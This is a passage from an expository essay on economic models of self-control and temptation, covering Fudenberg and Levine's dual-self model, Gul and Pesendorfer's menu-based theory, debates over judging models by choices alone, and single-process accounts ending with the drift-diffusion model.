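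Suppose first that she has all her wealth at hand, that utility is logarithmic, and that g is linear with slope γ. She saves a constant share of her wealth, δ/(1 + γ(1 − δ)). If δ is 0.9, she saves 90% when γ is 0, so that control has no cost, and 75% when γ is 2. The cost of control makes her save less because restraint is more unpleasant when she has more money to spend.

Most people avoid temptation by keeping their money out of reach. In a second version of the model, each period has two parts. The consumer starts at a bank, where there is nothing to buy and therefore no temptation, and decides how much cash to take out. She then goes to a nightclub, where she can spend only what she brought. If nothing unexpected happens, she takes out exactly what she wants to spend, spends it all and never needs self-control. Her spending is then the same as that of a person with no self-control problem,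 so researchers could not tell the two apart from data on routine spending.

Fudenberg and Levine (2011), in *Risk, Delay, and Convex Self-Control Costs*, treat "pocket cash" as whatever amount the short-run self feels entitled to use. This could be a mental allowance of $100 for the evening rather than money in a pocket. They defend this definition by arguing that the theory implies a figure for pocket cash, the amount a person spends over the short-run self's lifetime, and that anyone can check whether the figure is plausible.

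Some people ration themselves by limiting what they keep on hand, for example by buying cigarettes in single packs although cartons are much cheaper per pack. Fudenberg and Levine point out that a law allowing cigarette shops to open only on the first of the month could backfire, because some of these smokers would stock up for the month and then smoke more with cartons at home.

### Windfalls and small gambles

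Suppose the shopper is at the nightclub with $40, all of which she planned to spend, and unexpectedly wins some money. Under her plan, the fortieth dollar was worth as much to her spent as saved. Each further dollar she spends brings slightly less pleasure, so without a self-control problem she would bank nearly all her winnings. But in this model, holding back a dollar also lowers her utility by γ times the pleasure that spending it would have given. Spending a dollar is therefore worth 1 + γ times the pleasure it brings.

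With logarithmic utility, the pleasure from an extra dollar of spending is 1/c, and a dollar in the bank is worth about 1/40. She keeps spending until (1 + γ)/c falls to 1/40, which happens at c = 40 × (1 + γ). With a γ of 2 that is $120, so she spends any windfall up to $80 in full. If she is patient, she saves almost everything above that. If the same $80 had arrived as a rise in the value of her shares, she would have spent very little of it.

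Fudenberg and Levine's model addresses a puzzle that Matthew Rabin raised in 2000. Many people would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $105. If they judge gambles by their effect on lifetime wealth, and would refuse this one at any wealth below $350,000, then with $340,000 they must also refuse an even chance of losing $4,000 or winning $635,670. Hardly anyone would refuse that. In the model, a person judges the two gambles against different amounts. She would spend small winnings tonight, so she compares them with her pocket cash, and with logarithmic utility she rejects the small gamble if she has less than $2,100 to spend. She would spread large winnings over her lifetime, so she accepts the large gamble if her wealth is at least $4,026. Someone with $300 in pocket cash and $300,000 in wealth therefore rejects the small gamble and accepts the large one, as most people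 would.

This explanation does not require two selves. In quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a common model of impatience, a person multiplies the value of everything after the present by an extra factor β below 1. Fudenberg and Levine show that if β equals 1/(1 + γ), a quasi-hyperbolic person at the nightclub ranks all gambles exactly as the person in their dual-self model does. Choices there therefore cannot distinguish a γ of 2 from a β of one third. The models can make different predictions in other situations. In one example, a person has four periods in which to write a report, and the cost of writing it rises from 3 to 13. The quasi-hyperbolic model can predict that she writes it in the second period, whereas in the dual-self model she plans to write it in the second or third period only in a knife-edge case.

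People might also limit their pocket cash for a simpler reason, fear of theft. A person with this motive would have to cover an unexpected loss by spending less that night, so she too would be cautious about losses. But she would treat winnings in cash and winnings in the bank alike, and would show little aversion to gambles that offered only small gains.

### Why the cost must be convex

The cost function g is convex if each additional unit of restraint costs at least as much as the one before, and strictly convex if it costs more. If g is linear, the model is consistent with a formula that Gul and Pesendorfer derived from assumptions about choices alone. Fudenberg and Levine wanted g to be strictly convex, mainly because people who are holding digits in memory more often give in to the temptation of cake.

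Suppose cake gives a shopper 2 units of utility now and nothing later, while salad gives her nothing now and 7 later. To choose salad, she has to resist a temptation of 2. If g(v) = v², resisting lowers her utility by 4. Salad is then worth 3, so she chooses it over the cake. If remembering digits already uses one unit of control, resisting the cake raises the total to 3 and lowers her utility by a further 9 − 1 = 8. Salad is then worth −1, and she chooses the cake. If instead g(v) = 2v, resisting lowers her utility by 4 whether or not she is remembering digits, so she chooses salad in both cases.

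Convexity is necessary here only because the example adds the load to the temptation inside g. The cost could instead be linear, with a slope that rises under load. If the slope rose from 2 to 3, resisting would cost 6, salad would be worth 1, and she would again take the cake. Fudenberg and Levine acknowledge that the two versions fit the dessert experiment equally well. They prefer the convex one because, if a memory task makes resistance harder, they would expect a more attractive temptation to do the same.

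A third dessert could distinguish the two versions. Suppose the shop adds a sundae that gives 3 now but takes away 3 later, and that the shopper has nothing to remember. The temptation is now 3, even if she doesn't take the sundae. With the squared cost, salad is worth 7 − 9 = −2. Cake is worth 2 − 1 = 1, because she gives up only one unit of immediate pleasure, and the sundae is worth 0. She takes the cake, although she would take the salad if the shop didn't offer the sundae. With a linear cost of slope 2, salad is worth 1 and the others 0, so she still takes the salad. Fudenberg and Levine make the same point with broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream. The convex model thus allows choices that no single ranking of the desserts could produce.

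Uncertainty offers another test. Suppose there is no sundae and the salad's later benefit is only 5. With the squared cost, the salad is worth 5 − 4 = 1, less than the cake's 2, so she takes the cake. Now suppose she has to choose before a coin toss decides whether she gets any dessert. The cake is then worth 1 on average. The salad's average benefit is 2.5 and resisting an average temptation of 1 costs 1, so the salad is worth 1.5 and she chooses it. With a linear cost, the coin toss halves every value, so she takes the cake both times.

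Fudenberg and Levine found this pattern in an experiment by Gideon Keren and Peter Roelofsma. When both payments were certain, 82% of people preferred about $175 now to $192 in four weeks. When each payment had a 50% chance of arriving, 39% did. For payments 26 and 30 weeks away, the figures were 37% and 33%, so uncertainty made much less difference when neither payment was immediate. Quasi-hyperbolic discounting cannot explain this, because in that model a 50% chance halves the value of both payments and leaves their ranking unchanged. But the evidence is thin. Keren and Roelofsma tested 60 and 100 people in the two conditions, and Bethany Weber and Gretchen Chapman did not find the effect in a very small sample.

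The same mechanism yields the Allais paradox, the best-known violation of the standard theory of choice under risk. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, people first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain money. They then choose between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500, and many take the chance of $2,500. The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, so anyone who maximises expected utility and takes the certain money in the first pair must take the 34% chance of $2,400 in the second.

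In the dual-self model, the short-run self is cautious because it thinks of the prize as money to spend tonight, while the long-run self is nearly indifferent to risk because it would spread the prize over a lifetime. They disagree about both pairs of options. Near-certain money is a strong temptation, so further restraint takes a lot of effort and the short-run self's caution carries a lot of weight. When the chance of any prize falls to a third, the temptation shrinks, further restraint takes less effort, and the long-run self gets the gamble it prefers. If g were linear, so that effort rose in proportion to the temptation resisted, the short-run self's caution would carry the same weight in both pairs and no reversal could occur. The convex model also rules out the opposite reversal, in which people gamble in the first pair and play safe in the second, which experimenters rarely observe.

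If the paradox comes from temptation, it should disappear when the prizes are too distant to tempt anyone. Manel Baucells and Franz Heukamp tested a closely related paradox. With immediate payment, 58% of people preferred a certain €9 to an 80% chance of €12, but only 22% preferred a 10% chance of €9 to an 8% chance of €12. When payment was delayed by three months, the figures were 43% and 21%. The gap narrowed from 36 points to 22, which supports the theory. To explain the remaining gap, one would have to suppose that some people's short run lasts more than three months.

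### Fitting the numbers

A model with a free cost function can fit many results one at a time, so in their 2011 paper Fudenberg and Levine asked whether a single set of plausible parameters would fit several experiments at once. They took the parameters from other sources where they could. For someone on the median American income of $28,000 a year, they set pocket cash at $40 a day. They estimated the short-run self's risk aversion from laboratory choices between lotteries with prizes of up to about $350.

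Most of the data were consistent with a person who discounts the future at 1 to 7 percent a year, a short-run self with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of about 2, and a short run of one day. The coefficient measures how strongly a person dislikes gambling a given share of her resources, and 2 is a modest value. Macroeconomists often use 1, whereas subjects' caution in one laboratory experiment would imply about 30,000 if they had measured their winnings against lifetime wealth.

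The three applications succeeded to different degrees. The explanation of Rabin's puzzle hardly depended on the exact parameters, and the explanation of the Allais paradox needed a plausible level of risk aversion. The paper describes the fit to the data on mental load as "very sensitive to the exact parameter values chosen". Those data came from four groups of 13 to 22 Chilean high-school students, which is too few for a firm estimate.

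The choices used in the calibration also constrain the model's parameters only loosely. Pocket cash of $20 with risk aversion of 1.17 fits the median lottery choices about as well as $40 with 1.43 or $80 with 1.90, and Fudenberg and Levine state that such combinations are observationally equivalent. The Allais choices are consistent with a wide range of curvatures for g, as long as g is not linear.

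The spending level at which self-control begins is a bigger difficulty. At median income and risk aversion, the model can explain Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais paradox only if self-control begins at about 8 times daily pocket cash. Allais's original version, with prizes of up to $5 million, requires about 4,300 times. A survey of household windfalls found that people spent 94% of each extra dollar up to about a tenth of their annual income, and 2% of each dollar beyond. The theory predicts this pattern, but the survey implies a threshold of about 70 times daily pocket cash. Fudenberg and Levine concede that it is hard to reconcile these figures with the behaviour of one person. They add that prospect theory, the main rival, does not fit its own supporting data with one set of parameters either.

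### Repairing the timing

The second deficiency they admitted concerns time. A short-run self that lives for one day is fully tempted by a prize tonight and not at all by a prize tomorrow, but in experiments the effect of delay is gradual. The length of a period also matters in ways it shouldn't. A commitment made one period before a temptation can be very valuable, while one made in the same period is worthless, even if a period lasts only a second.

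Convex costs make the problem worse. Suppose the shopper faces two of the original choices between cake and salad at once. Two salads are worth 14 later, but resisting both cakes has a self-control cost of 4² = 16, which leaves −2. Two cakes are worth 4. One of each is worth 2 + 7 − 4 = 5, so she chooses that. If the choices come in separate periods, she picks salad both times. In the original model, therefore, a one-second pause between the choices could change her order.

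Fudenberg and Levine (2012), in *Timing and Self-Control*, revised their earlier model in two ways. First, the short-run self cares somewhat about the future, though less than the long-run self does, so a temptation weakens gradually as it moves further into the future. Second, self-control draws on a stock of mental resources that takes time to refill. Resisting one cake therefore leaves less for resisting the next, and two choices in quick succession have nearly the same outcome as two choices at once.

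Adding a stock that self-control drains removes some implausible predictions of the earlier model with fixed conditions. It also allows a pattern that the earlier model ruled out, in which a person resists a persistent temptation for a while and then gives in, or even pays a fee to have the temptation removed. But the stock cannot be observed directly and has no natural units. The strain of resisting could rise because control drains the stock faster and faster, because the stock refills unevenly, or because each unit is worth more when few remain. Fudenberg and Levine show that these explanations cannot be told apart from people's choices alone.

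### When one side takes over

In 2004, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel built a model of addiction in which a person cannot always exercise self-control. In a cold mode, she weighs the consequences of taking the drug. A cue, such as the smell of smoke for a smoker, can put her into a hot mode in which she takes it whatever she would have decided in the cold mode. As Fudenberg and Levine put it, self-control is costless in one mode and infinitely costly in the other. Taking the drug in the hot mode is a mistake, which she can avoid only by staying away from the cues.

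The two kinds of model should make different predictions when the stakes rise. If self-control takes a finite amount of effort, a large enough reward will get a smoker to abstain, whereas no reward will stop a smoker in the hot mode. The test can only be partial, because a smoker who refuses the largest reward an experimenter can offer might still accept a larger one. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that observed choices would reveal much difference between regretting a mistake and regretting an act committed when restraint was unusually difficult.

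Other models in this family use different triggers. In Masatlioglu and Vu's model, chance determines whether System 2 is in control. In one by Francesco Cerigioni, a person repeats past choices when the situation is familiar enough. Embrey argues that having a chance of acting without any thought differs from discounting the future heavily, because only the person who discounts heavily has chosen the consequences of her habits.

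In *Choice and Process* (2008), Jess Benhabib and Alberto Bisin describe their model, in which deliberation can always take over at a fixed cost, b. When an automatic process and a controlled process would choose differently, the controlled process intervenes if the gain exceeds b, which does not depend on the size of the reward or the length of the delay. In a choice between money now and money in t periods, the later reward is worth δ^t × u − b.

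A fixed cost b makes people look impatient over small amounts and patient over large ones, as studies of discounting have found, because b matters less as the amounts grow. A typical person might be indifferent between $15 now and $60 in a year, and also between $250 now and $350 in a year. If utility is linear in money, a yearly discount factor of 0.81 and a cost of about $34 fit both answers, though two parameters will usually fit two numbers. When Benhabib, Bisin and Andrew Schotter estimated the model on experimental choices, it fitted better than either hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Fudenberg and Levine conjecture that their model could explain the pattern too, since people in it save out of large sums and not small ones.

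The two models differ more sharply in how spending changes with income. Suppose that the controlled process values consumption x at −(x − 4)², so that 4 is ideal, that control costs b = 4, and that the automatic process consumes everything available. With an income of 3, both processes would consume 3, so there is no conflict. With an income of 5, the automatic process consumes 5, which is worth −1. Control would reduce consumption to 4, but that is worth 0 − 4 = −4 after the cost of control, so control isn't exerted. At an income of 6, both options are worth −4. At 7, the automatic process would consume 7, which is worth −9, so control is exerted and consumption falls to 4. Consumption therefore rises with income up to 6, then drops to 4 and stays there, because control is worth its cost only when the temptation is large.

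In Fudenberg and Levine's model, consumption rises one for one with a windfall up to a threshold, then more slowly, but never falls. The survey of household windfalls looks more like this pattern than like a drop in consumption. However, the survey reports averages, which could hide individual drops if people have different thresholds.

Benhabib, Bisin and Shachar Kariv looked for a drop in consumption when income rises in a laboratory experiment, where they could follow individuals. About half of the first 20 subjects showed it. This is encouraging, because most models rule out such a drop, but the sample is tiny and erratic choices would also produce some drops. To count as evidence for a fixed cost, the drops would have to be more common than that, and consumption would have to fall to the same level each time. Benhabib and Bisin also suggested recording how long people take over these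 decisions, because a model of automatic and controlled processes has implications for response times as well as choices. By 2008 nobody had done this for their model.

The table sets out the prediction that does most to separate each model from the others.

| Model | What determines the choice | Distinctive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Thaler and Shefrin | A planner restrains a separate doer in each period | People control themselves by the methods that firms use on employees |
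| Loewenstein and O'Donoghue | A deliberative process restrains an affective one at a cost | People misweigh probabilities when they judge risks |
| Brocas and Carrillo | The long-run self offers bundles to a short-run self with private information | Consumption rises with effort even if restraint costs nothing |
| Fudenberg and Levine, 2006 and 2011, convex cost | The long-run self pays more for each further unit of restraint | People resist more when the prize is less likely, and a temptation they reject can change what they choose |
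| Fudenberg and Levine, 2012 | As above, with a stock of control that runs down and refills | People resist a constant temptation for a while and then give in |
| Bernheim and Rangel | A cue triggers a hot mode | In the hot mode, no reward is large enough to produce restraint |
| Benhabib and Bisin | Control takes over when its benefit exceeds a fixed cost | Consumption drops when income passes a threshold |

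## The case for judging models by choices alone

The models in the previous section disagree about what happens inside a person, but economists have tested them almost entirely on what people choose. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) think economists should test them only on choices, as they explain in *The Case for Mindless Economics*. In their view economics is about choices, so a story about two selves adds nothing to a model beyond the choices it implies.

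They argue that evidence from psychology or neuroscience no longer matters once it has led an economist to propose a new theory. If the theory predicts choices that the old one did not, economists can test it by observing choices. If it predicts the same choices, the change is "vacuous". Suppose a theorist explains the shopper's purchases by an impulsive self that wants cake and a patient self that restrains it. If this implies that she will walk further to a shop with no cake, economists can see whether she does. If it implies nothing new about her choices, it only restates the old theory.

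Gul and Pesendorfer accept psychology as a source of ideas, and they accept experiments as evidence against a model when people make choices that the model rules out. They object to rejecting a model because of a brain scan, and to measuring a preference by anything other than choice. They argue that no physical examination could identify how averse to risk a person is. A blogger at Econlib (2006) granted that results in one field cannot contradict a field that studies something else, just as a study of cats cannot disprove a theorem about prime numbers. But he complained that Gul and Pesendorfer come close to making economics a separate subject by definition.

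The argument combines two claims that Dietrich and List (2016) separate in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. The first, about evidence, is that economists should test theories only on choices. The second, about meaning, is that two theories with the same implications for choice are the same theory. Dietrich and List reject both, but the second would not follow even if the first were true. Archaeologists have little more than pots and ruins to go on, yet their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, choices might be the only evidence about a shopper's mind without being all there is to know about it. Dietrich and List also see no reason to permanently fix what counts as evidence, since physicists have learned to detect particles that once seemed purely theoretical.

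### Temptation without a second self

Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, had already shown how a theory could explain self-control without a second self. In their example, a person prefers in the morning to have a vegetarian lunch but knows she will crave a hamburger at lunchtime, so she may choose a vegetarian restaurant. An economist who watched only what she ate could not tell her from someone who simply likes vegetables. Gul and Pesendorfer also consider the earlier choice, in which she ranks the menus.

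In the standard theory, a menu is worth as much as the best thing on it, so a longer menu can never be worse. A person who strictly prefers the shorter menu contradicts that theory. Gul and Pesendorfer give the value of a menu x as

W(x) = max over p in x of [u(p) + v(p)] − max over q in x of v(q)

Here p and q are options on the menu. The commitment utility, u, is what an option is worth when it is the only one available. The temptation utility, v, measures how strongly an option attracts her at the moment of choice. She picks the option with the highest u + v, a compromise between her considered ranking and her craving. The last term is the v of the most tempting option. If she takes that option, the two v terms cancel and the menu is worth its u. If she takes something else, she loses the difference in v between the most tempting option and her own pick, which is the self-control cost.

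Suppose salad has a u of 7 and a v of 0, and cake has a u of 2 and a v of 4. A menu with only salad is worth 7, and a menu with only cake is worth 2 + 4 − 4 = 2. With both on the menu, salad scores 7 and cake scores 6, so she takes the salad, but the menu is worth only 7 − 4 = 3. She eats the same lunch as from the salad-only menu but is worse off by 4, so she would give something up to keep the cake off the menu. If the cake's v were 6, its score would be 8 and she would take it. The longer menu would then be worth 2, the same as the cake-only menu.

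The formula represents a person's ranking of menus, and Gul and Pesendorfer derive it from four conditions on that ranking. She must be able to rank all menus consistently, and the ranking must not jump when the options change slightly. Independence requires that if she prefers menu A to menu B, she also prefers a gamble between A and a third menu to the same gamble with B in place of A. Independence also assumes that she doesn't mind whether she learns the outcome of the gamble before or after choosing from the menu.

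The last condition, set betweenness, does most to describe temptation. If she likes menu A at least as much as menu B, the menu that combines them must be no better than A and no worse than B. This assumes that options she doesn't take can only hurt her, and that only the most tempting one does. Suppose that from the combined menu she would take something in A, and that the greatest temptation is in B. The combined menu cannot be better than A, because B adds only options she won't take. It cannot be worse than B, because she could take what she would have taken from B alone and face the same temptation. In the example, the menu with both dishes is worth 3, between 7 and 2.

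Gul and Pesendorfer prove that a ranking of menus meets all four conditions exactly when some u and v reproduce it through the formula. An economist can also recover u and v from the ranking. The ranking of menus with one option gives u. To find v, the economist can change the temptation that the person resists and see how much less she values the menu. If a sundae with a u of 0 and a v of 6 replaces the cake, she still takes the salad, but the menu is now worth 1 instead of 3. This drop of 2 is the difference in temptation between the sundae and the cake, which the economist could not have found from her lunches alone. However, Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman later proved that a person who expects to give in some of the time can rank menus in the same way.

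In Gul and Pesendorfer's model, one set of preferences explains both the choice of restaurant and the choice of lunch, so they can say that the person is better off without the temptation. In Strotz's older theory, a morning self chooses the restaurant to constrain a lunchtime self with different tastes, so removing the hamburger benefits one self at the expense of the other. When v is very large relative to u in Gul and Pesendorfer's model, the person always gives in and behaves as in Strotz's theory.

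Set betweenness excludes some familiar kinds of temptation. A shopper might resist cake alone or crisps alone but find resisting both exhausting, so a menu with both could be worse for her than a menu with either one. She might also not know in advance which food will tempt her. Gul and Pesendorfer acknowledge such cases but set them aside to stay close to the standard theory. Dekel, Lipman and Aldo Rustichini argue in *Temptation-Driven Preferences* that the forms of temptation the axiom excludes may matter in applications.

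Experiments suggest that some people prefer a smaller menu, though fewer will pay for one. *Temptation*, a survey of these theories by Lipman and Pesendorfer (2011), describes an experiment in which Marco Casari offered people $100 in a few days or $110 later. When he moved both payments further into the future, 65% of people switched from the smaller payment to the larger one. Of these people, 61.5% agreed to bind themselves to the larger payment in advance when this was free, but only 17.9% did so when it cost $2. The 17.9% figure is better evidence of temptation, because someone who feels no temptation loses nothing by accepting a free commitment. It may understate how common temptation is, since $2 was a fifth of the $10 people gained by waiting.

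### Where the two-self model gives the same formula

Fudenberg and Levine's model reduces to Gul and Pesendorfer's formula when the cost of self-control is linear. Let U be an option's total value to the long-run self and P the immediate pleasure it gives. With a cost of γ per unit of pleasure forgone, choosing p from a menu is worth

U(p) − γ × (largest P on the menu − P(p))

which is the same as

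[U(p) + γ × P(p)] − γ × (largest P on the menu)

If u = U and v = γ × P, this is Gul and Pesendorfer's formula. The salad and cake above are the ones from the previous section, where cake gave 2 units of pleasure at once and salad was worth 7 later, with γ set to 2. When the person chooses a menu ahead of time, the short-run self has nothing at stake, so the long-run self can pick the menu it prefers without effort.

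In this case, no choice of menu or lunch could show whether two selves are playing a game or one person is maximising the formula, so Gul and Pesendorfer regard the two accounts as the same theory. Fudenberg and Levine partly agree, writing that the selves could equally be two subsystems of a single self. They keep the selves because doing so lets them use introspection and physiological evidence to work out how a person might rank menus.

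Strictly convex costs break the formula because they violate independence. In the previous section, a coin toss over whether she got dessert moved the shopper from cake to salad. A coin toss can also reverse her ranking of menus. If the cost of resisting a temptation of size t is t², the menu with salad and cake is worth 7 − 2² = 3, less than a menu with only a sandwich, which is worth 3.5. If she orders before a coin toss decides whether she gets anything, the sandwich is worth 1.75 on average, less than the menu with salad and cake, which is worth 3.5 − 1² = 2.5.

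A theorist can drop independence without adopting two selves. *Uphill Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2009) extends Gul and Pesendorfer's theory to convex costs by giving up independence and keeping the other three conditions. Economists can therefore use choices, such as those in the coin toss, to tell whether costs are linear or convex, so the dilemma holds on this point. Fudenberg and Levine adopted convex costs partly because of the idea that self-control and memory draw on related mental resources, but economists can test for such costs without measuring any resource.

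### Measuring the state in between

Benhabib and Bisin agree that economics aims to explain choice, and that nobody should reject standard decision theory because neuroscientists find no utility-maximising process in the brain. They also agree that an explanation should predict behaviour outside the data that suggested it, but they think data on mental processes can improve those predictions.

They imagine a psychological state s, such as excitement, that depends on a person's circumstances z, such as the size of a discount:

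s = γ × z

choice = α × s

This γ is unrelated to the cost of self-control. An observer who sees only circumstances and choices can estimate the product αγ but not α or γ separately. Suppose each dollar of discount raises one shopper's excitement by 2 units, and each unit adds $3 to her spending. For another shopper, each dollar of discount raises excitement by 6 units, and each unit adds $1. Both spend $6 more for every dollar of discount, and an economist could describe both as maximising the same utility function.

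The difference appears when something else changes their excitement. If the shop plays music that raises it by one unit, the first shopper spends $3 more and the second $1 more. A researcher who had measured excitement during the sale, perhaps by heart rate or the skin's electrical response, could have predicted this. A supporter of Gul and Pesendorfer could reply that economists should play the music and watch what people buy. That would show the effect of this music in this shop, but the effect would again be a product of two numbers, and the next change would need its own experiment. The researcher who measured excitement can predict the effect of anything whose influence on excitement is known. This assumes that the measurements track excitement and that a unit of excitement has the same effect on spending whatever caused it.

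Benhabib and Bisin also expect measuring excitement to make the estimate of αγ itself more precise. Within a single data set, this is true only if excitement varies for reasons other than the discount. If excitement followed the discount exactly, a researcher who knew the discount would learn nothing more about spending by measuring excitement. Benhabib and Bisin treat this other variation as a detail that doesn't affect their argument, but the gain in precision depends on it.

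Unmeasured states can also make sensible people look inconsistent. A shopper who always takes cake when hungry and fruit when not has a stable ranking in each state, but an economist who doesn't know when she is hungry may conclude that she has no stable ranking. Even an economist who cares only about choices would then need to observe her hunger to recover her preferences.

Tourists in Britain often look the wrong way before crossing the road. Gul and Pesendorfer would describe this mistake as a subjective constraint on what the tourist can do. Benhabib and Bisin object that economists would have to invent a new constraint for each mistake, whereas a model of how attention overrides habit could explain many mistakes at once. Such a model must itself specify what is automatic and what is controlled. They also warn that adding a measured state to an equation explains no more than observing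 that people buy more ice cream in hot weather, unless a theory also explains what determines the state.

The existing work was disappointing by this standard. Benhabib and Bisin complained in 2008 that the few models of both choice and process, including their own, had been tested only on choice data, which wasted much of their power to explain and predict. Another example was Ariel Rubinstein's similarity procedure. A person who compares two delayed payments first checks whether one is better in both amount and delay. If not, she checks whether the payments are similar in either amount or delay, and if they are similar in one, she decides by the other. She might take $100 today over $102 in a month because the amounts are similar, but $120 in 61 months over $100 in 60 months because the delays are similar. Rubinstein's experiments supported this procedure over a common formula for discounting,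 but nobody had tested what it implies for response times. Brain-imaging studies, by contrast, collected data on processes without a formal model of what the data should look like.

### Behaving as if

Economists have a standard defence for a model that describes no real mental process. Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage argued in 1948 that expected utility theory assumes only that people choose as if they calculated expected utilities. Many behavioural economists reject this defence. Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein hold that the ultimate test of a theory is how accurately it identifies the causes of behaviour, and behavioural models are supposed to do better on this test than standard ones.

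Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, doubts that behavioural models describe the mental processes behind people's choices. To follow expected utility theory literally, a person would have to multiply the utility of every outcome by its probability, add the results for each gamble, and compare the totals. In the later version of prospect theory, she would also have to order the outcomes, separate gains from losses and transform cumulative probabilities. Moscati thinks both procedures are too demanding for people to carry out, even unconsciously. He extends the argument to other models of choice under risk and over time, and to the simple rules that psychologists such as Gerd Gigerenzer propose as realistic alternatives.

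Two-self models also seem open to the objection that nobody could solve their equations. Fudenberg and Levine's long-run self has to foresee and influence the choices of a lifetime of short-run selves, which is a harder problem than the standard consumer faces. If the standard model is only an as-if model because nobody could solve its equations, adding a second self hardly makes it more realistic.

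Moscati regards as-if modelling as legitimate and wants to keep psychological ideas such as preference and belief, because they help explain choices as well as predict them. He doesn't think that using these ideas commits an economist to believing they describe something real, though he limits this view to current decision theory. Dietrich and List hold that the same terms refer to real mental states, and that choices are evidence of those states. But they also argue that a theory of the mind need not be a theory of the brain, and they agree with Gul and Pesendorfer that economists should not reduce decision theory to neuroscience.

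### What the disagreement turns on

When two models imply the same choices in every situation, the dispute is about what economics is for. Someone who only wants to predict purchases can treat them as one model, but someone who wants to know whether a shopper has one process or two has to look at data other than her choices.

For everything else, the dispute is about whether knowing the process improves predictions of choice, which evidence could settle. Harrison and Ross (2010), in *The Methodologies of Neuroeconomics*, describe a case that favours Gul and Pesendorfer. Investors learn in different ways how often to trade, but brokers' fees and news of other people's returns push them all towards roughly the same rate. A psychologist who had studied one investor for years might predict her trades better than an economist, but the economist would still be better at predicting the average investor,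 or what investors would do in a new market. Harrison and Ross argue that Gul and Pesendorfer write as if economists knew in advance that individual differences disappear like this, when often they do not.

In finance, evidence other than choices might help to test models. Share prices swing more than standard models predict, and prices alone cannot show whether this is because investors' tolerance of risk changes or because their expectations are irrational. The blog Noahpinion (2015) pointed out that surveys of expectations might distinguish the two, and that anyone who could predict prices from surveys could make money. The same post found psychology's contributions to economics modest but real, and found hardly any from neuroscience.

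Harrison and Ross report that the best models of how people discount the future allow both discount rates and the curvature of utility to differ between people. These models include only as many variables for how people decide as researchers need to estimate a few parameters from the data. Harrison and Ross declined to choose between models with one self and models with two, because the data on spending over time were not yet rich enough to favour either.

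## The case for a single process

Economists introduced a second self to explain behaviour that a patient, accurate decision-maker would not show, such as hasty errors and caution over small gambles. Defenders of a single-process account keep one decision-maker but drop the assumption that she is accurate. They argue that a process working with noisy information and limited effort will sometimes be quick and careless and at other times slow and careful, and that many of its errors will be biased in a predictable direction.

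### The same rules, fast or slow

Kruglanski and Gigerenzer (2011), in *Intuitive and Deliberate Judgments Are Based on Common Principles*, argue that intuitive and deliberate judgements both follow rules, and often the same ones. By a rule they mean an if-then link between a cue and a judgement. A baseball fielder chasing a high ball watches it and adjusts his running speed to keep the angle of his gaze constant. Sailors learn the same rule as an explicit procedure. If another boat stays at a constant angle, they change course, because the two boats will otherwise collide. Practice can also make a rule faster to use, as when a pianist no longer has to think about a passage she once worked out note by note.

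If the rules are the same, a theory has to explain how people choose among them. Kruglanski and Gigerenzer propose two steps. First, the task and the person's memory limit which rules are available. The person then chooses among those rules based on how hard each is to apply, how much attention and motivation they can spare, and how well they think it suits the situation. Distracted people can use only the easy rules, while people with attention to spare can consider all the available ones but may still pick a simple rule, because simple rules sometimes work better. For example, picking the player with the more familiar name predicted the 128 men's singles matches at Wimbledon at least as accurately as the official rankings.

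The best evidence for a single process concerns rules that two-system accounts had assigned to one system or the other. Woo Young Chun and Kruglanski gave people base rates (how common each category was), which people often neglect when they judge a single case. When the base rates were short and simple, people used them even under cognitive load. When people had to combine figures from several subsamples, they used the base rates only if they had attention to spare. Experiments on persuasion tested a supposedly low-effort rule, "trust the expert". People relied on it under load when one line of text established the expertise. When they had to work out the expertise from a long curriculum vitae, they relied on the rule mainly when they could concentrate, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

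These results count heavily against any theory that assigns statistics to System 2 and rules of thumb to System 1. They count less against Evans and Stanovich, who define the two types by their demands on working memory rather than by the content of the rule. They could say that using a base rate stated in one short line needs only Type 1 processing, and that using one scattered over several samples needs Type 2.

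Kruglanski and Gigerenzer also reinterpret belief bias. In one experiment, people read that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive. The conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes is true but does not follow, yet 71% accepted it. The two-system reading is that belief overrode logic, but Kruglanski and Gigerenzer argue that two rules gave different answers and the stronger one won. If so, a well-practised logical rule should resist interference better, and they cite studies in which tutoring improved people's logical answers. They also attribute the feeling of believing two contradictory things at once to conflicting rules. A whale seems to be a fish by the rule that things resembling fish are fish, and a mammal by the rule that biologists are right about animals.

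This shows that two answers can conflict without coming from different systems. But the theory is stated only in words, and "rule" is broad enough to cover both a visual illusion and a theorem of probability. A single-process account needs a mathematical model to predict how often people err and how long they take.

### A tally that runs until it is large enough

The drift-diffusion model describes a choice between two options as a running tally of noisy evidence. Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, compare the process to a mental tug-of-war. Suppose a shopper prefers salad to cake. The tally starts at zero and drifts towards salad at an average rate v, which is larger the stronger her preference. Random disturbances of size s also push it in both directions. She takes the salad if the tally reaches a first, and the cake if it reaches −a first.

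Waiting improves the evidence because the drift adds up steadily while the random steps partly cancel. With v and s both equal to 1, the drift moves the tally by 0.01 in a hundredth of a unit of time, while the noise typically moves it by 0.1, so the path is nearly all noise at first. Over a whole unit of time, the drift moves the tally by 1 and the noise typically moves it by about 1.

The chance that she ends up with the better option is

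1/(1 + exp(−2va/s²))

and the mean time she takes is

(a/v) × tanh(va/s²)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The table shows some results with s equal to 1.

| Drift, v | Threshold, a | Chance of the better option | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 60% | 0.99 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 69% | 3.80 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 |

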